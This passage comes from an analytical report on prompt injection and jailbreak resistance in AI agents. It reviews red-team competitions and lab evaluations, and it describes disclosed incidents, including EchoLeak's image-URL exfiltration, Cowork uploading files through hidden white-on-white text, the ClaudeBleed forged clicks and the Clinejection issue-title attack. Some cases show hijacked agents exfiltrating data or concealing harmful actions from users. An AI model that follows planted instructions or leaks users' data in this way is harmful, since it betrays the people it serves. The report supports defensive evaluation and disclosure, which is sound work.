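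*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had reported a similar gap in a lab's own model in January 2025. CAISI staff tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. With testers from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), they developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the result shows that a model can resist known attacks well and still be very vulnerable to new ones.

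The same tests show that a lab conceals important differences between attacks if it publishes only their average success rate. CAISI tested five hostile goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the owner's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% with 25 attempts at each goal. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success whatever the goal, 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some goals must have stayed hard to reach. Attacks that ran a malicious program on the owner's computer succeeded often, and such a program can let the attacker do almost anything else.

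An adaptive attacker can succeed with a small model. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built a common platform for testing injection defences and used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to rewrite attacks in response to each defence. The rewritten attacks got past many of the defences. Defences that did well on one kind of task often did badly on another. Attacks were hardest to stop when the attacker's goal matched the user's own task. For example, if the user asks the assistant which account a supplier uses and a hostile email states the wrong one, the email contains no injected instruction to detect. Geng and colleagues describe this as prompt injection turning into disinformation. Training a model to ignore injected instructions does little to prevent it, and neither does trying to detect them.

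### Human attackers in open competition

The testing company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack frontier models for prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest such test of indirect injection described in this literature. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers had about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

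The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of around 320 per scenario, and found at least one working attack in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. Gemini's success rate was therefore 17 times that of Opus per attempt, but less than three times per scenario. A lab can use the rate per attempt to estimate roughly what one hostile email is likely to do, and the rate per scenario to assess what a persistent crowd can do.

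For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the contestants were running out of attacks. Near-copies may explain part of this, because the organisers removed only word-for-word duplicates, so someone who changed a few words in a working attack could score with it again. The organisers found one family of nearly identical attacks, all from one contestant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

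Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can do with one planted message, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have made them easier to fool. But in 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a reply that didn't reveal it. If the email assistant forwards the sales figures and mentions this in its summary, the attack counts as a failure even though the attacker has the figures. The rates therefore mostly measure harmful actions that the owner won't notice. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it leaves out the harmful actions that the agent reveals, so the rates aren't an upper bound on harmful actions overall.

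This choice of criterion may also help explain why Geng and colleagues report high success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *PIArena*, while contestants succeeded on only 1.0% of attempts against it. Attacks in *PIArena* only had to change what the model wrote, for example by adding a phishing link or a false claim that a subscription had expired. The contest mostly required a harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read so that the recipient would miss it.

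The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on one of the weaker models, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5. An archive of old attacks, most of which worked on weaker models, will therefore make a strong new model look more secure than it is. The archive is still useful for checking whether a new model has become worse and for comparing generations. For example, the replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

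Customers can't tell how robust a model is from how capable it is. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance, and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance. Meta's SecAlign-70B was trained to resist injection, but it belonged to the group of open-weight models that generally did worse than Claude and GPT. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* therefore recommends such contests to help users compare the models they might adopt.

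### Stronger models as attackers

By autumn 2026, attacks from this contest had almost stopped working on the newest Gemini models. Kurakin and colleagues at DeepMind built a harder test to find out whether the problem was nearly solved. In each of its 100 scenarios, an agent is partway through an ordinary task, such as booking a tutor, and the attacker plants text in a tool's output to make the agent use an unrelated tool, such as one that records the user's blood pressure. The attack succeeds only if the agent picks the right tool and fills in nearly every detail as the attacker wanted. The attacker is a group of cooperating AI agents that share a limit of 320 queries per scenario and can't see the targeted agent's reasoning.

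The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the defender resisted every attempt. The attacking agents used Gemini 3.8 Flash in some tests and Gemini 4 Argon in others.

| Defender | 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
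| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from attackers at the level of 3.8 Flash, but a stronger attacker with about twice as many queries beat it in a third of the scenarios. If Google had tested only with the weaker attackers, it could have truthfully reported that no attack succeeded.

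Attacks on Argon succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. If every query had had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 26%. With only 100 scenarios, some of the difference may be luck, but it is what one would expect from attackers who learn as they go. In another comparison, Argon attacked 3.8 Flash, which resisted about 35% of the time when Argon started each scenario afresh and 5% when it could use what had worked in earlier ones. Real attackers also remember what worked, so a test that wipes the attacker's memory between scenarios understates what they can do.

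Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenders become less resistant as attackers become more capable. Their data support this, but the decline is uneven. At 150 queries, average resistance across all seven defenders was 42% against 3.6 Flash, 39% against the more capable 3.8 Flash, and 23% against Argon. They also suggest that models that are better at hacking in general tend to be better at injection. This is plausible, but they compared only five attackers, and GLM-5.3 did far better than 3.8 Flash on a hacking benchmark but only slightly better at injection.

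Even so, the result means that a robustness figure goes out of date while the model stays the same. Customers may use a model for a year or more after release, and attackers will have better models by then. GPT-Red had already shown that a specially trained attacker can outdo human contestants, but OpenAI keeps that model private. Argon, by contrast, is a general-purpose model. A lab should therefore retest the products it still sells whenever a clearly stronger model appears, including one of its own.

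All the Gemini results come from models tested without Google's outside protections, such as safety classifiers, so they measure the model's own resistance and are only weak evidence of the product's. Downloaded open-weight models come without such protections, so their test results are closer to what users get. If one of these models resists only 1% of attacks, a company that connects it to its email would have to rely almost entirely on permissions to limit the damage.

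### Whether harmless goals exaggerate the danger

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals for the attacker, such as getting the hijacked agent to record someone's blood pressure. A model may refuse to send money to a stranger because it recognises theft, even if it has been fooled about who is giving the instruction. Harmless goals remove this second safeguard, so the test measures only whether the model keeps to its user's instructions.

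The results therefore probably overstate the danger of blatant attacks. A smaller test from the same study gives some support for this. The researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its outside protections on, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, whose goals are openly malicious. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 queries per scenario, they succeeded in only 6. In their own scenarios, GLM-5.3 succeeded against the same model about 89% of the time. But the two tests differed in their goals, protections and number of queries, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the goals.

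Much real damage, however, looks harmless as it happens. Forwarding a spreadsheet and marking an email as read are both ordinary office work. Kurakin and colleagues also cite Glukhov and colleagues' point that someone can assemble ransomware from harmless-looking parts. A model's sense of what is harmful gives little protection against such attacks, and the blood pressure test may even be too easy for the model. Its hostile requests have nothing to do with the user's task, whereas a competent attacker would ask for something that fits the task. On the other hand, each scenario needs only one wrong action, while an attack that needs several fails if any one of them fails.

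The 34% is therefore a poor guide to how often Argon would empty a bank account, but a much better one to how often a determined attacker could get it to do something that looks routine. Labs could measure the difference by testing the same model on both kinds of goal, with the same attacker and budget, and publishing both rates. This would show how much of a model's resistance depends on the attacker being obvious.

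### Hours and dollars to a universal jailbreak

Testers have often measured how long it takes to jailbreak a model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. For requests about biological misuse, the time they needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of the institute's team, gives the times as about 10 minutes for the first model and over seven hours for the second.

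The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The gain is real, and Davies says he would have been very happy to hear of it six months earlier. But it comes from comparing two models on one subject, and the starting point is low because the first model fell to a public attack that the team already knew. The figure therefore compares the 10 minutes it took to try a known attack with the seven hours it took to find a new one.

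The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies widely by subject. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects, so the five-hour figure applies only to the subjects the lab chose to protect. Between providers, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment in classifiers and training. He sees little evidence that models become harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable, which agrees with what the injection contest found.

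The institute's latest figure is from 2026, when its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

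The drop from seven hours to six does not show that defences weakened, because the subject and the model differed and the testers had had more practice. Davies says his team's methods have become more sophisticated each time defences improved, so an hour of their work in 2026 probably achieves more than an hour in 2025. He calls time a "pretty rough metric", which seems right. It also measures only how hard a jailbreak is to find. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, the next person can use it in minutes, and protecting the public then depends on how quickly the lab notices and fixes it.

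Money is easier to compare across tests than hours of expert time, because testers differ in skill. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while FAR.AI did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the time it spent attacking them. Attackers can choose which model to use, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's extra work protects the public less if a similarly capable model costs $300 to break.

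### Thousands of single requests

A universal jailbreak is a demanding target. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, set a lower one, a single harmful answer, and applied it to 7,826 harmful requests. The first round, in June, covered Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later one added Fable 5.1. The requests ranged from malware and child exploitation to copyright infringement. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, and an answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, from five different companies, agreed. The figures are percentages of attempts:

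| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Repeated rewording with feedback | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| One rewording, counting only requests the model answered | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |
| Repeated rewording, counting only requests the model answered | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |

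The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is as wide for jailbreaking as for prompt injection. A lab that tested Opus 4.8 only with fixed disguises would have reported one-fiftieth of the success rate that adaptive attacks achieved.

The last two rows correct for unanswered requests. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the requests in the first two adaptive families, while Opus 4.8 gave none to 9%. Among the requests that each model did answer, repeated rewording worked about equally well on both. Franco correctly concludes that Fable 5's apparent advantage against this attack comes largely from refusing more often. But all of these requests were harmful, so refusing was the right response. The correction would count against Fable 5 only if it also refused harmless requests at a high rate, and the study doesn't test any. An empty answer might also come from one of Anthropic's classifiers rather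 than the model. Opus 4.8 complied with 21.9% of the attempts to get help with exploiting software flaws, and both Fable models complied with none, as one would expect from the strict cybersecurity filters around Fable.

Fable 5.1 looks worse than its predecessor, especially against a single persuasive rewording. This may not be a step backwards by Anthropic, because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two models. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the rates by similar amounts, and they didn't rise evenly. This argument isn't very convincing. An attack that consists of one rewording with no second try depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, so a better writer could make the most difference there. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would answer the question, but as Franco says, nobody has done it.

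The results also depend on who the judges are and how many must agree. If one vote out of five is enough, attackers succeeded on 10.39% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 9.91% against Fable 5.1, so Opus looks weaker. If all five judges must agree, the rates for the same answers are 1.37% and 4.11%, and Fable 5.1 looks weaker, with three times the rate of Opus. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, considered 20% of the disputed answers harmful, while the other four considered 58% to 67% harmful. Fable 5 did best under every rule, so its first place is fairly solid, at least for the attackers used.

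None of these judges had to decide whether the answer would work. A wrong recipe is of little use to an attacker, and earlier research found that some jailbreaks make a model noticeably worse at science. Labs can no longer count on that loss of ability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. More capable models lost less accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all the jailbreaks. Some loss remained on questions that need long reasoning, and early tests suggested a substantial loss when the model worked as an agent. A lab whose safety argument relies on such losses should measure them for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

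### What a test result has to state

One report could accurately say that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack while another accurately says that it failed in a third of scenarios. Readers can reconcile the two only if each report specifies the attacker, the attacker's budget and access, which protective layers were on, and what counted as success.

Labs should report each item in detail. For the attackers, they should state whether they had seen the defence before, what tools they used and whether they could build on earlier successes. Calling them "expert red-teamers" is not enough. Labs should give results at several points along the attack budget, since one number can't show whether success was levelling off or still climbing when the test stopped. The description of access should include any view of the model's reasoning. Argon's resistance to attacks by 3.8 Flash fell from 100% to 92%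 when the attacker was shown Argon's reasoning. Labs should also define success and give the unit of measurement, because a rate per attempt and a rate per scenario can differ 70-fold on the same data, as they did for Opus 4.5.

A lab should publish two figures, one for the bare model and one for the product as customers use it. The first shows how well the model resists an attacker who has got past the outer defences, and helps companies that build on the model plan their own defences. The second shows the risk to people using the lab's product.

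If attackers fail in all of 100 scenarios, the true rate of successful attacks in similar scenarios could still be about 3%, by the statistical "rule of three". That estimate applies only to attackers like the ones in the test, not to stronger ones.

Reporting all this takes little space and doesn't require publishing the attacks. One sentence is enough for the agent-swarm study: a group of agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, with 320 queries per scenario and no view of the defender's reasoning, made the bare model take a specified unrelated action in 34 of 100 scenarios.

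## Deployed agents and the permissions they are given

By March 2026, OpenAI was designing its products on the assumption that some attacks would fool the model. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering used to deceive people, rather than direct commands hidden in a web page. In a 2025 example, an email was written to look like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It asked the reader's assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance service. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

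OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss this kind of prompt injection, because recognising it is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filters often lack the necessary context. It therefore compares the agent to a support worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the worker's employer caps refunds and uses software to flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls they would place on a person in the agent's position.

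The comparison is useful, but it leaves out scale. Support workers differ from one another, and one who falls for a trick may warn the rest, whereas an attack that works on one copy of a model tends to work on the others. If an attack works half the time and a cap limits each loss to $50, an attacker who reaches 10,000 assistants can still take about $250,000. A lab therefore needs limits and monitoring across all its users as well as a cap for each user.

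OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to decide where to put controls. A source is any way for an outsider to influence the agent, such as an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending data to a third party. ChatGPT's main guard between the two is Safe Url, which tries to detect when information from the conversation is about to reach a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it doesn't report how often Safe Url misses a leak.

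### Controls in current products

The large vendors ship overlapping sets of controls, each of which leaves something open:

| Control | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Codex and ChatGPT's Canvas run code in one | The agent can damage or leak whatever is inside |
| Limited network access | Claude Cowork can reach only approved domains | Data can leave through an approved domain |
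| Logged-out browsing | ChatGPT Atlas | A hostile page can still cause a false answer |
| Permission for each site | Claude for Chrome | An approved site can carry hostile text |
| Confirmation of consequential actions | ChatGPT's agent before a purchase, Copilot Cowork before an email | The user may approve without reading |
| Checks on outgoing links | ChatGPT, Atlas and Deep Research | The check may miss a leak, or the user may approve it |

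Some products add stricter supervision for sensitive work. When OpenAI's agent is on a banking site, for example, it pauses if the user switches to another tab. In December 2025, Google announced that its agent in Chrome would have a second model, which doesn't read web pages directly and can veto actions that don't serve the user's request.

Users have less say over these controls than the list suggests. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five products from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser. OpenAI's own rules, such as the pause before purchases, still apply there, but users can't add rules of their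 own, like a ban on sending passport details to anyone except an airline.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposals, mostly from academic research, for letting users set permissions. They checked whether each proposal required little work from the user, defined its rules formally, and left enforcement to predictable software or the user's own decision. No proposal fully met all three criteria, so labs can't yet adopt a finished design, but many go further than current products in at least one respect.

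### Leaks through approved routes

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image. The employee's browser would then send the data out when it loaded the image, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft blocked images from most outside addresses, but the attack went through a Microsoft service on the approved list. Aim Labs had reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

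Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work, had a similar gap in January 2026. Two days after Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes connecting the agent to a folder of confidential property files and giving it a document containing invisible instructions. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork's network restrictions allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, where the attacker had an account. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but PromptArmor also stole customer records through Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model.

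Anthropic already knew about the weakness because Rehberger had reported it in an earlier Claude product. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its discovery to October 2025, about three months before Anthropic extended the same design to a product for people who aren't programmers. The work required the folder permission but not permission to upload files to other people's Anthropic accounts. Restricting uploads to the user's own account would have stopped this attack with little downside.

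Microsoft promises in its documentation that its agent, Copilot Cowork, will ask before sending an email or posting in Teams, the company's workplace chat service. But according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the agent doesn't ask when the recipient is the user, and users can't change this. These messages can contain images that load from an outside address when the user opens them. PromptArmor used such images to send out links that let anyone download the user's files. The attack worked in all five trials. That is too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but a true rate below about half is unlikely.

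PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, called this a risk in the system's design rather than a specific bug, and published it so that users would know what they were accepting. As a workaround, it suggests that administrators block file downloads, but this also stops employees from printing files or opening them in Microsoft's desktop apps. Microsoft could instead stop agent-written messages from loading outside images, which would close this route while leaving the files usable. The risk matters most for tasks that users schedule to run repeatedly, because nobody is watching when the agent acts.

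### A browser extension that accepted forged clicks

In August 2025, Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that operates websites using the accounts the user is logged in to. Two days earlier, Willison had predicted that no one could build such an agent safely. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

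In April 2026, the security firm LayerX showed that other browser extensions could take control of Claude for Chrome, a flaw it called ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome trusted anything that came from the claude.ai page, including commands from another extension running a script there. In May, Anthropic limited such commands to nine fixed tasks, a change The Hacker News (2026) considered a real improvement. But three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar, and Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click that started a task came from a person.

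Manifold Security reported the forged-click flaw on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. Eight releases later, the code hadn't changed, although Manifold said one added line would reject forged clicks. The Hacker News independently inspected the extension and found no patch as of July 14, 54 days after the report.

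Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting, where Claude still asked the user to approve the task, and 9.6 with "Act without asking" turned on, where the task ran silently. The attacker needed a malicious extension in the victim's browser and could choose only among the nine tasks. The Gmail task looks for promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*. Manifold demonstrated the forged click but did not show it being used to steal mail.

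Better model training would not have helped, because the attack worked the same way with Opus, Sonnet and Fable. It required no hostile text, and the model was following instructions from its own software. Labs that sell agents therefore need ordinary software security practices, including fixing flaws promptly, as well as robust models.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that published problems in other companies' agents within about ten days the same month. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes hidden text on a web page that made Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, rewrite the file listing the tool servers it connects to and start one controlled by the attacker. Such a list doesn't restrict an agent that can edit it. In Cursor, another coding tool, a link that appeared to open a code review could run a program outside the sandbox.

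### Attacks with real victims

All of these were demonstrations by researchers, but an attack on Cline, which makes a coding agent, reached real users in February 2026. Cline had Claude Code sort the problem reports filed on its public GitHub page. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) explains that anyone could file a report, its title went into Claude's prompt, and Claude had permission to run any command. The researcher Adnan Khan published the weakness on February 9, after Cline did not respond to his private disclosure.

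On February 17, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For eight hours, everyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, an AI agent they hadn't asked for. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a report with a prompt injection in its title. Cline, as the deployer, had allowed the agent that sorted these reports to run arbitrary commands, which the task didn't require. Anthropic supplied the component that connected Claude to GitHub, so it could at least make that component block command access when Claude handles reports from strangers, unless the deployer explicitly overrides the restriction.

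Cases this well documented are rare, so the best figures on real attacks come from searches for planted text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators had planted 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to expose bots, keep AI systems from using the content or improve a reputation. Visitors' comments and posts accounted for under 2%. In tests of injections on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models could see the page's structure.

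Google searched several editions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Few aimed to steal data, and those were crude. Some tried to make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to succeed. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites. Forcepoint took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

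Both archive searches began with known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they would miss the polite, plausible messages that OpenAI considers most effective. Neither search covered email, and Google notes that the archive omits most social media. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that crude injections are rare on public web pages, but not that effective ones are rare in the messages an email assistant reads.

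Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure, based on the security company's own monitoring. Detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. This doesn't contradict the web searches, which counted pages rather than prompts. But the detections aren't confirmed attacks, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would report a similar share even if there were no attacks. The rise is more informative than the level, provided Check Point didn't change its detector or its mix of customers.

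Signs of criminal interest were clearer by summer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found live sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that cybercriminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. Neither finding shows how much money anyone lost, but they suggest that OpenAI's November 2025 statement that it hadn't seen attackers adopt the technique widely may soon be out of date.

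### Whether people read what they approve

Many of the controls end by asking the user for approval, so they protect only users who read the request. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 people for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).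 Using both human review and the classifier would have stopped only six more.

Anthropic ran this study to support its own product. The testers weren't risking their own code, and people who were would probably catch more.

Other evidence points to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that users' review of actions contributed to 105 of 290 problem reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

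Strict defaults also protect less when users switch them off. Anthropic found that half of its active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

People may pay more attention when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. A lab could therefore ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo, and show the user exactly what will be sent and to whom.

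### Warning users and the cost of stricter defaults

Anthropic advised people using Cowork to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison, whom PromptArmor quotes, objected that it is unfair to ask this of ordinary users who aren't programmers. The demonstrations support him. In Cowork, the hostile text was tiny and white on a white background, and the theft happened without any approval step. In Copilot Cowork, the user couldn't see the malicious message in the agent's activity record even after clicking on the action.

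Anthropic also told users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, while promoting it as a way to organise their desktops. OpenAI's advice to give agents narrow instructions has limits. VentureBeat describes an attack on Atlas that OpenAI's automated attacker found. The user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI responded by releasing a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. A warning can help people decide whether to use a product, but a lab shouldn't count it as a safeguard against text the user can't see.

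The labs reply that stricter defaults make agents much less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping for approval. Sandboxes avoid the interruptions, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability. Anthropic also reports that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Those customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from customers who didn't.

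This is a good argument against constant permission prompts, but a weaker one against blocking unnecessary routes for data to leave. Blocking uploads to a stranger's account would hardly have inconvenienced Cowork's users. Labs also have reason to choose defaults carefully, since many customers add little protection of their own. In VentureBeat's survey of 100 technical decision-makers, only about a third said their organisation had bought dedicated defences.

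Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from August 14. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier allows actions it judges safe and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

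The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. Automatic review had a clearer benefit for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to these systems. In a separate test, auto mode's classifier missed 7% of attacks built to find its weaknesses, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Automatic review is probably better than relying on a tired user to approve actions, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed, while withholding a permission blocks any attack that needs it.

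### Attacks missing from the record

Public records omit attacks that nobody noticed. Manifold's researchers warn that misuse of a browser agent may be hard to detect because the browser's activity and network connections can look normal. The records also rarely show how many attacks failed. If attackers make $A$ attempts, a share $p$ succeeds and someone discovers a share $d$ of the successes, the expected number of known cases is

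$$N=A\,p\,d.$$

Ten known thefts could result from 2,000 attempts, if 1% succeeded and half of the successful ones were discovered. They could also result from a million attempts, if 0.1% succeeded and 1% of the successful ones were discovered. There would be 20 thefts in the first case and 1,000 in the second, even though each attempt in the second case was less likely to succeed.

We also can't use the records to rank vendors, because researchers choose which products to examine, and more of them choose popular or newly released agents. Anthropic's frequent appearance in the 2026 findings therefore doesn't show that its agents are less secure than Google's. Labs can supply some of the missing information by publishing how many attempts they blocked, how many successes they confirmed and how much of their traffic they searched. When a vendor says that no customers were affected, as Microsoft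 did after EchoLeak, it should also explain how it checked.

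## What labs publish and how they handle reported flaws

Customers get most of their information about a model's resistance to attack from its developer, which chooses the tests and the results that go in the system card. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the prompt injection figures of four developers and found no two on the same scale. Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser on 31.5% of attempts with safeguards off. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for resisting attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. Google gave no rate for Gemini 3, and Meta's figures were for its guardrail software rather than a model.

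OpenAI's score means a failure rate of 3.7%, against 31.5% for Anthropic, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests differed. OpenAI used attacks it already knew, while Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack 129 web environments with ten tries at each. With safeguards on, Anthropic's rate fell to 0.5%. VentureBeat counts the 31.5% in Anthropic's favour. That is fair as a judgement of Anthropic's openness, because customers can plan for a high failure rate if they know about it, but the figure isn't evidence that Anthropic's model was safer.

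### One model, many attack rates

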